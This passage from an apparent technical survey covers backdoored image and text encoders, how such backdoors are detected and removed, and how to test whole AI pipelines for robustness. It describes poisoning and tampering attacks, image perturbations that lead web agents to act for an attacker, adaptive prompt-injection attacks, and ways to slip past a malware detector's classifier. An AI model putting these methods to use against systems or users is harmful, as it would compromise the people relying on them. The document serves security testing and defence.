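DIFE did not cover chat models, but Liu and Zhang tested BadEncoder on the image encoders of two of them. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's caption mentioned the main subject of the attacker's picture. On average over five datasets, BadEncoder succeeded in 99% of attempts with MiniGPT-4, which uses an encoder called EVA, but in only 2% with LLaVA, which uses a larger CLIP model than the one in the DIFE audit.

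BadEncoder damaged the CLIP encoder so badly that LLaVA did poorly even on pictures without a trigger, so this result does not mean that LLaVA's language model neutralized the attack. Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP had too little capacity to both learn the backdoor and keep its normal abilities. But in the DIFE audit, BadEncoder worked on the smaller CLIP and left clean accuracy at 97.6%, so the training settings or the type of target may also have mattered.

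Their test of poisoned training data gives a clearer reason to expect differences between uses. They tried contrastive poisoning and Liang's BadCLIP, both of which almost always controlled the classifiers in the DIFE audit. Here they aimed to make triggered images resemble one particular picture, but the average similarity to that picture rose by at most about 0.03, and by about 0.01 or less in most tests. Poisoned captions can link a trigger to a class, which is all a classifier needs, but they contain few of the details that a chat model would describe. Similarly, the experiments with perturbed images fooled classifiers at similarities too low to control a generator.

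In speech models, too, the task affects whether a backdoor survives. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) reused single components of a tampered speech model in new pipelines. Only the audio encoder passed on the backdoor, and only in emotion recognition, where the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time.

### Tampered text encoders in image generators

Image generators use the text representation, for which the DIFE audit reports no results. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, an attacker needs to tamper with only one text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has three, and *Tuning Just Enough* tested attacks on every combination of them with four aims: replacing the whole picture, one object, the style or an action. The smallest set of tampered encoders that worked as well as all three depended on the aim, so leaving some encoders clean protects against some kinds of change better than others. The attack required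 changes equivalent to less than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters, so tampering requires few resources even when a generator has several large encoders.

The trigger still has to get into the prompt. A prompt-editing tool could insert it, and *Tuning Just Enough* points out that people also copy prompts from strangers.

A tampered encoder can also do damage when no trigger is present. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the backdoor from *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022). In one version, a trigger makes the generator produce a black-and-white picture. Given the prompt "a black and white photo of a cat" without the trigger, the tampered generator produced a picture of the cat in colour.

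They measured how far each prompt's embedding had drifted from the clean encoder's:

$$\text{drift}(x)=1-\cos\big(\tau_{\text{clean}}(x),\,\tau_{\text{tampered}}(x)\big)$$

The test of the black-and-white backdoor used 120 prompts that asked for this style in various words and 120 neutral prompts. Average drift was 9.43 times as large for the style prompts as for the neutral ones. The ratio was 3.17 for a backdoor that makes pictures blurry and 1.50 for one that inserts a dog. Neutral prompts hardly moved in the black-and-white test, so a large ratio alone does not mean a large shift.

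The generated images are better evidence of harm. Chen and Zhu generated each image twice from the same random noise, once with the clean encoder and once with the tampered one, and used an untampered CLIP to measure how well it matched its prompt. For black-and-white prompts, the similarity fell by as much as 0.10, about a third of its usual value, though this figure appears to describe the worst-affected prompts, not the average one. Similarity barely changed for neutral prompts, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

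Chen and Zhu explain the damage by two conflicting demands in the tampering. Triggered prompts have to move towards the target, while ordinary prompts are supposed to stay where they are. Let Δ(x) be the shift in the embedding of prompt x, and let x₀ be a prompt for the target itself. For a similar prompt, at a small distance δ from x₀,

$$\Delta(x_0+\delta)\approx\Delta(x_0)+J\,\delta$$

where J describes how quickly the shift changes around the target. The first term can stay small while J becomes large, so the target prompt barely moves but its neighbours do. Their measurements fit this account: around the target style, small changes in wording altered the shift more than they did elsewhere, and the shifts were concentrated in a few directions.

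Ordinary quality checks can miss such damage because they average over all kinds of prompts. If 1% of test prompts lose 0.10 in similarity and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by only 0.001.

For the dog backdoor, Chen and Zhu found no significant loss of similarity (p = 0.83), but they argue that the worst cases reveal hidden damage. At the fifth percentile, prompts about dogs lost 0.026 and unrelated prompts lost 0.023, but at the first percentile the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. These figures hardly support a claim of severe damage. A backdoor that changes only one token's embedding in the text encoder also did little damage. The clearest harm therefore comes from retraining the encoder to produce a style. The tests cover short, formulaic prompts on an old generator.

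### Finding and removing backdoors

The detection method DECREE looks for a small pattern that gives many different images nearly the same embedding. It flags an encoder as suspicious if the pattern is small enough to score below 0.1. DECREE caught the BadEncoder backdoor in both of Liu and Zhang's encoders. It missed their own backdoor, which scored 0.220 in CLIP and 0.498 in EVA, because they had trained those encoders to ignore every pattern except the real trigger.

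BackdoorIDS instead checks each image when it arrives, using only that image and the encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs a likely trigger for each class of a CLIP classifier. Further training on images with the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels reduced the attack success rate in classification to below 10%. The method requires a list of classes, which a search engine or an image generator does not have. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) works without guessing the trigger. It trains the encoder on clean image-caption pairs while pushing its embeddings away from those of the tampered version, until they are far enough apart that the backdoor is presumably gone.

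Removing the trigger's effect may not repair the drift in a generator. Chen and Zhu argue that methods which neutralise the trigger word leave the embeddings of other prompts, including damaged ones, almost unchanged. They recommend training the encoder to match a clean reference encoder on a wide range of prompts. A developer who has a clean reference could often load it instead, so the repair is mainly useful when the tampered copy has learned to do something the original cannot.

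## How to test the robustness of a whole pipeline

Hardening an encoder or checking it for backdoors does not show a developer how the complete system behaves under attack. Testing each component separately and combining the scores can make the system look weaker or stronger than it is.

Resizing, one of the simplest stages of an image pipeline, can weaken some attacks and make others possible. Most encoders accept only one image size, so a program first shrinks or crops each upload. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) notes that researchers often skip this stage and give altered images directly to the model under attack. When the tests included each model's usual resizing and cropping, the attacks worked less well. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes images that look like one picture at full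 size but become a different picture when a program shrinks them. Hardening the encoder would not help against these attacks, because it correctly encodes the picture it receives, which no person saw.

### Scores for single components

Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) argue in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, which studies antivirus software, that testing a component in isolation can misjudge security. The test can underestimate security because earlier components may weaken an attack before it arrives, or overestimate it because an attacker can concentrate on inputs that get past every component. Suppose two filters each miss 20% of attacked images. With these same component scores, 4% of the images get past both filters if their misses are unrelated, but 20% do if both filters miss the same images.

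Their detector has three levels. Signatures, which are known byte patterns, block familiar malware. A classifier then examines the file without running it and estimates how likely it is to be malicious. If the estimate is uncertain, an emulator runs the file and another model classifies it by its behaviour. The researchers altered 700 malware files without changing what the programs do, and compared four attackers. One knows nothing about the system and prepares the files using a surrogate model. The others know the signatures, the classifier, or both.

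In the standard version of the system, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when the attacker did. A test with an uninformed attacker would therefore have greatly overstated the protection they provide.

Faster versions of the system accept a file as harmless, without running it, if the classifier's estimate is low enough, so an attacker can bypass the emulator by fooling the classifier. The version that skips the emulator most readily still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms, so a test on unaltered files would not have revealed the problem. That version's third model was also trained on only 3,373 emulator reports, compared with 67,611 in the standard version, and stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two levels.

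These malware detection percentages do not carry over to CLIP, but image pipelines can have a very similar shortcut. If a content filter approves every upload with a very low CLIP score for explicit content and sends only doubtful cases to a slower model, an attacker needs to fool only CLIP.

### A graph of the components

An AI agent that operates a website for a user is also a pipeline, and a program can check whether the agent did what the user asked. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses such agents to develop a method called Agent Robustness Evaluation. The method represents the system as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow (an edge) runs from it to any component that uses its output. For example, an arrow may run from a captioner that describes the pictures on a page to a second model that uses the descriptions to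 choose the next click.

Each edge has a weight that measures how much of the attack passes along it. Let c be an output that passes along edge e. Its adversarial influence A(c) is the tightest upper bound on the attack's success rate, given c, if the attacker does not interfere with any later component. The weight is the average over many runs:

$$\lambda(e)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_e}\big[A(c)\big]$$

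In the experiments, A(c) is 1 if a model that followed caption c perfectly would carry out the attacker's goal, and 0 otherwise.

In an example from the paper, 80% of the captions carry the attacker's goal, and the next model follows half of them. The edge after the captioner has a weight of 0.8, because a model that followed every such caption would have failed in all of those runs. The edge after the second model has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so this model halves the attack's influence. A developer who replaces only the second model can reuse the 0.8 and measure only the edges after it.

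The bound holds whatever later components do with these captions, but a better attack on the captioner could raise the 0.8. The bound also fails if the attacker can reach a later component by another route.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 200 tasks in a classified-ads site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is another user of the site, who can change one image by up to 16/256 per colour value. The image takes up less than 5% of the page. The attacker's goals included making the agent report a wrong colour or put the attacker's product in the shopping basket. The researchers judged success by the final state of the site or the agent's answer, without using a CLIP model.

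Among the 2024 models tested, the highest success rate was 67%, for GPT-4V with an open captioner whose weights the attacker had. With GPT-4o and the same captioner, the attack succeeded in 31% of tasks, although 92% of the captions carried the attacker's text. In another test, GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and the attacker prepared the image using four CLIP models. In that test, 38% of the captions carried the attacker's goal and the attack succeeded in 19% of tasks. GPT-4o therefore acted on about a third of the hostile captions from the open captioner and half of those it wrote itself. One possible reason is that the attack on the open captioner could insert long instructions, while the CLIP attack used short descriptions such as "a blue boat". How much of an attack a component passes on can therefore differ between attacks.

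The researchers then added components that normally improve an agent's work. An evaluator reviews the finished task and can trigger a second attempt, and a value function scores possible actions before the agent chooses one. The table gives the attack success rate for the GPT-4o agent with the open captioner.

| Added component | Added component not attacked | Added component also attacked |
|---|---|---|
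| None | 31% | – |
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% |

These rates mean that the unattacked evaluator cut the attack's success by 19% in relative terms, while the attacked evaluator raised it by 16% and the attacked value function by 23%. The paper's summary figures differ slightly, with a 23% reduction in the introduction and increases of 15% and 20% in the abstract. With 200 tasks, a rate of 31% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 25% to 38%, so differences of five to seven percentage points could partly be due to chance. Comparing results task by task could narrow this uncertainty.

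The edge weights show how an evaluator can do harm. The unattacked evaluator accepted hostile first attempts in 18% of tasks, and second attempts added 7%. The attacked evaluator accepted hostile first attempts in 21% of tasks. It also rejected some good attempts and gave the agent advice that served the attacker, so second attempts must have added 15%.

Reusing a weight can also reveal a gap in how a defence was tested. In one defence, GPT-4o captions each image separately and overrides the open captioner if the two disagree. This reduced the success rate of the attack on the open captioner to almost zero. But under the CLIP attack, GPT-4o's own captions carried the attacker's goal in 38% of cases, so the graph gives only an upper bound of 38% on that attack's success against the defence, and the real rate could be much lower.

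In an image pipeline, the method should work best on intermediate outputs whose meaning someone can judge, such as a caption or a list of search results. It is harder to apply to an embedding, because it can be unclear what a "perfectly obedient" next stage would do with one. For example, some illusions fooled a classifier almost every time but never made a generator draw the target. A tester could avoid this problem by treating the encoder and the stage that uses its embedding as one component.

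### Later work on stages

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) still cites the 67% result and the finding that extra components can reduce robustness. No later study appears to have reused the edge weights, but several later studies measure attacks stage by stage.

Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Manifest-Assisted Retrieval in Artificial Intelligence Search*, recommend keeping the original set of trials as the denominator at every stage. They illustrate this with an attack by Yin and others on a system that retrieves texts, reranks them and generates an answer. Cumulatively, the attack survived retrieval in 91.0% of 200 trials, reranking in 62.5% and generation in 48.0%. The conditional rate for generation, counting only trials in which the attack's text reached the generator, is 48.0/62.5, or 77%. Reporting only the 77% would make the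 attack look much more effective than it was, and the 48% alone would not show where it failed.

*APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that make payments, records four stages: the attack runs, the model requests a transfer, a separate authorisation layer decides whether to allow it, and the transfer either goes through or does not. At one level of the test, the prompt tells the model to call the transfer tool, and the layer denied all 9,385 requests. The attack looks very successful if measured by the model's requests, even though no transfer went through. Neither result measures how easily an attacker could trick the model, because the experimenters had told it to request transfers.

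*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses graphs, but to try to work out from the record of a failed run which agent and step caused the failure.

### Attributing faults to components

Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, propose a way to find the component at fault without labelled data. They run the system on an image and on a corrupted copy, record what each component does, and compare the two records. Each component's two outputs must together satisfy conditions called metamorphic relations, which take the place of a correct answer. For example, a classifier should give a traffic sign the same label with and without fog.

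Let S_i(t) be 1 if component i satisfies all its conditions in test t, and 0 otherwise. The whole system's score S(t) is the product of these values, so the system fails if any component breaks a condition. A component's failure contribution is the share of failed tests in which it broke a condition, and α_i is its share of the total:

$$FC_i=\frac{\sum_t \big(1-S_i(t)\big)\,[S(t)=0]}{\sum_t [S(t)=0]},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{FC_i}{\sum_j FC_j}$$

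The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if false. Suppose a detector broke a condition in 80 of 100 failed tests and a classifier in 40. Their contributions are 0.8 and 0.4, which are two thirds and one third of the total contribution. The program also adds to a component's count if that component ran on only one of the two images.

In the main test, Chowdhury and D'Souza corrupted railway photographs with simulated noise, blur and weather, then ran them through a rail-inspection system. The system's detector finds objects along the track and passes some of them to one of five classifiers, such as one that reads speed signs. Only two of the classifiers ran. The reported scores with fog were 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for the main-signal classifier. The detector also scored highest for each of the nine other corruptions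 in the results.

These scores should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.85 for fog and only 0.25 for one type of noise, so they cannot be the shares that the formula defines. Their ranking may still be informative. The method did better on a simpler check, where it estimated the accuracy of three separate image classifiers to within two percentage points without labels.

Several features limit its use for security tests. A system "failure" here means that some component changed its output too much, even if a later component corrected the error, so a tester who wants to know whether the pipeline absorbs an attack needs to also record the final result. The detector's conditions require that the objects found in the corrupted image be a subset of those found in the original. If these conditions are taken literally, a detector that finds nothing satisfies them. The tests also used corruptions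 rather than attacks, and an attacker would search for the changes that do the most damage.

As Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge, the scores measure correlation, not cause. If the detector draws a box in the wrong place and the classifier misreads the sign, both are blamed. An intervention can show which one caused the error. *Multimodal Graph Learning* (2026) recommends keeping everything before the changed component fixed and rerunning the steps that depend on it. In the rail system, one could give the classifier the foggy image with the box from the clear one. If it now reads the sign correctly, the detector was at fault. Wang and colleagues similarly isolated the effects of image cleaners and visual encoders by changing only the component being tested and keeping all later ones the same. Swapping the halves of tampered encoders relied on the same logic.

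### End-to-end attacks

Unlike an encoder-only attack, an end-to-end attack looks for the perturbation that most often produces the final result the attacker wants:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\epsilon}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} g\Big(\varphi\big(\theta(p(x+\delta)),\,\omega_k\big)\Big)$$

Here p is the preprocessing, θ the encoder and φ the rest of the system. The ω_k are random draws, such as a generator's starting noise, and g measures how fully the result meets the attacker's goal.

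An encoder-only attack and an end-to-end attack can select different perturbations. Suppose the right image leads a search by 0.04, and the embeddings of the right and wrong images are a distance of 1 apart. One permitted perturbation moves the query embedding by 0.14, but by only 0.01 in the direction that favours the wrong image. Another moves it by 0.06, including 0.05 in that direction. The encoder-only attack selects the first because it moves the embedding further, but this leaves the ranking unchanged, while the end-to-end attack selects the second and reverses the ranking. A failed encoder-only attack therefore does not show that the system is safe. The text-to-video generators, for example, resisted attacks on their text encoders but not an end-to-end attack.

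End-to-end attacks are slow. Ponte and colleagues did not run one because every step would have had to wait about 8 seconds for the emulator, and at 500 queries per attack, a single file would have taken more than an hour. They therefore describe their robustness figures as upper bounds, since an end-to-end attacker would do at least as well. Attacking an image generator is also slow, because the generator has to produce pictures for every candidate. A practical compromise is to use the encoder to find a few hundred promising candidates and test only those on the whole system. This could still miss perturbations like the second one in the example, so the shortlist should also include some candidates that move the embedding less.

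Testing one attack at a time can also miss effective combinations. *Cascade* (2026) notes that a component that paraphrases the user's query may disable an attack on the language model behind it. But attacks that fail individually may succeed when an attacker combines them against different components.

### Adaptive attacks

An end-to-end attack on a defended system should take the defence into account. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applies the computer security standard that a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers, with plenty of computing power, cannot reliably evade it.

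Results for language-model agents suggest how much an unsuitable attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average, compared with 41.8% for the best adaptive attack. However, the fixed attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so part of the gap may come from this selection.

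For CLIP, *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) proposes a defence that adds its own perturbation to each incoming image, chosen to push the embedding as far as possible from its current position. The main results assume that the attacker does not know about this. For the adaptive test in the appendix, the researchers include one step of the defence in the attacker's calculation. If f is the image encoder, η the step size, δ⁰ a random starting perturbation and t_c the text embedding of the right class, the attacker raises the classification loss

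$$L\Big(f\big(x+\delta^0+\eta\,\nabla_{\delta}\|f(x+\delta^0)-f(x)\|\big),\;t_c\Big)$$

So the attacker looks for an image that the classifier still gets wrong after the defence has changed it. JPEG compression, when used to clean images, needs to be tested the same way, as the adaptive illusions showed.

A weak attack and a strong defence can produce the same low success rate. To tell them apart, testers can raise the perturbation budget until the attacker can replace the whole image. If the attack still fails, its search is probably faulty, because that budget would allow a picture of the target itself. The success rate should also stop rising as the number of steps and random draws increases. If it is still rising when the test ends, the reported rate is too low.

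### Judges that share the attacked encoder

If experimenters know which image a search should return, they can compute Recall@k without a judge. For generated images, many studies use CLIPScore. If the attacked system contains the CLIP model that computes this score, or a closely related one, the score may reflect the attacked model's errors. How much this distorts published results is uncertain.

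The problem is most serious when the judge receives the perturbed image itself. If an attacker has altered a photograph of a dog until CLIP matches it with "a cat", CLIPScore will also give it a high score for that caption. But a classifier outside the CLIP family still gave most of the adversarial illusions their original labels.

A picture generated from an altered prompt does not contain a perturbation aimed at the judge, so the bias should be smaller, but it grows if the attacker uses CLIPScore to choose among many candidates. Suppose 1,000 altered prompts all produce equally good pictures, and CLIPScore has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest score will be about 0.032 below the average, although nothing is wrong with the picture. Scoring the chosen prompt again with new random noise removes some of this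 error, but not the part that comes from CLIP's errors on particular kinds of picture.

The choice of judge can also make a defence look better than it is. A developer who installs a hardened encoder and then uses it to score the pictures cannot tell whether the pictures have improved or the score has become less sensitive. If the pipeline generates several pictures and keeps the one with the best CLIPScore, evaluating that picture with CLIPScore will overrate it. Pictures should be scored against the user's original request, since scoring them against the altered request would hide the damage.

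Using another CLIP model as the judge, as Abad Rocamora and colleagues did, is better than reusing the attacked encoder, but illusions made on one CLIP model can also fool closely related ones. A more independent judge would differ in its training data and objective as well as its weights, such as an object detector trained on labelled photographs. A chatbot can answer questions about a picture, but its vision encoder may have been trained in the CLIP style, as Qwen2.5-VL's was. People who do not know which pictures come from an attack are the best reference, but they are slow and expensive.

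A tester can combine the two by having people label a sample and using it to correct an automatic judge. Let a be the share of successful attacks that the judge recognises, b the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, and r the success rate it reports. The corrected rate is

$$\frac{r-b}{a-b}$$

If the judge labels 90% of successful attacks and 10% of failed attacks as successes, and it labels 30% of all attacks as successes, the corrected success rate is 25%. The sample used to measure the judge's error rates has to include attacked pictures, because an attack may change those rates.

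### A test plan for an image search and generation system

In one example pipeline, sellers upload product photographs to a website. A user types a request, and CLIP finds the five closest photographs. A generator then produces a new picture from the request and the first photograph. One seller wants his umbrella to appear in as many of these new pictures as possible.

The plan starts with the inputs that outsiders can change, which here are the photographs, the requests and any downloaded encoder weights. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank attackers from those with only remote access to those who can touch the hardware, and list the parties a system has to trust, including model owners and software developers. The table gives the plan for the seller, who has only remote access, and marks which steps have a source and which are inferences.

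| Step | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted inputs | List what each outsider can change | Sourced: Wu and colleagues |
| Attacker | Let the seller upload one photograph, and repeat the test with more knowledge of the system | Sourced: Ponte and colleagues, Banerjee and colleagues |
| Clean baseline | Run the same requests without his photograph, with the unaltered one and with the perturbed one | Adapted from text search: Qian and colleagues |
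| Stage rates | Record the photograph's rank, the generator's input and the final picture | Sourced: Qian and colleagues |
| End-to-end attack | Optimise the photograph for its effect on the final pictures | Inferred for this system |
| Component swap | Replace one output and rerun everything after it | Sourced: *Multimodal Graph Learning* |
| Independent judge | Use people and a model unrelated to CLIP | Inferred |
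| Uncertainty | Resample whole groups of related trials and give bounds for unclear results | Sourced: Qian and colleagues |

Suppose the testers prepare ten perturbed photographs and try each one with 50 requests that they did not use to make it. The counts below are invented to show how to read the results.

| Result, out of 500 trials | No photograph added | Unaltered photograph | Perturbed photograph |
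|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's photograph among the first five | – | 2 | 200 |
| Seller's photograph first, so the generator receives it | – | 1 | 120 |
| Final picture shows his umbrella | 5 | 6 | 48 |

The attack succeeds in 9.6% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the unaltered photograph. Without the middle column, the testers could not tell the effect of the perturbation from the effect of adding another umbrella photograph. Most of the protection comes before generation, as the counts of 200 and 120 show. A search-only test would have given 40% or 24%, depending on which line the testers chose.

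The end-to-end attack may have to balance making the photograph a hub, so that it ranks first for many requests, against keeping the umbrella recognizable to the generator. If the generator uses the same CLIP encoder as the search step, the perturbation may also hide the umbrella from it. If it uses a different encoder, it will probably detect the umbrella. Sharing an encoder could therefore make this attack harder, although it makes other attacks easier. Testers can find this out only by scoring the attack on the final picture.

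The testers should also apply several attacks to each photograph, as Ponte and colleagues did with malware, and record the result of the most successful one. Because a generator uses random noise, they should choose the best attack using one set of random draws and measure it on another. Otherwise they will count lucky draws as successes.

Testers can swap a component to learn how an existing attack works or whether a new encoder is safer. For the first purpose, they keep the perturbed photograph and change one component's output. In the 120 trials where the generator received the seller's photograph, they can replace it with the photograph that would otherwise have ranked first, then generate again with the same request and random noise. If the umbrella disappears, it came from the seller's photograph. For the second purpose, they must perturb new photographs to attack the new encoder, as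 in the tests of hardened encoders.

The swap is slightly different when the attack alters the typed request, because the request reaches the generator both directly and through the search. Testers can give the altered text to the search only, the generator only, both or neither. If the attack succeeds in 6%, 12%, 30% and 1% of trials respectively, the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 30 − 6 − 12 + 1 = 13 percentage points.

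Some results will remain unclear, for instance when human judges disagree about whether an object is the seller's umbrella. Qian and colleagues report a range by counting such cases first as failures and then as successes. In their small pilot on text, which involved no live search, 21 of 24 answers adopted the attacker's claim and one was unclear, so the range was 87.5% to 91.7%. With 12 unclear pictures besides the 48 successes, the attack's success rate on the website would be between 9.6% and 12%.

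The 500 trials also contain less information than 500 independent ones, because each photograph appears in 50 of them. If results for the same photograph have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large, and the trials are equivalent to about 85 independent ones. In their plan, Qian and colleagues account for this by resampling whole groups of related trials and keeping the attacked and clean versions together. The difference matters most when an attack never succeeds. With 95% confidence, 500 independent trials without a success would put the success rate below about 0.6%, but 85 such trials would put it only below about 3.5%. Both limits apply only to the attacks that the testers tried.
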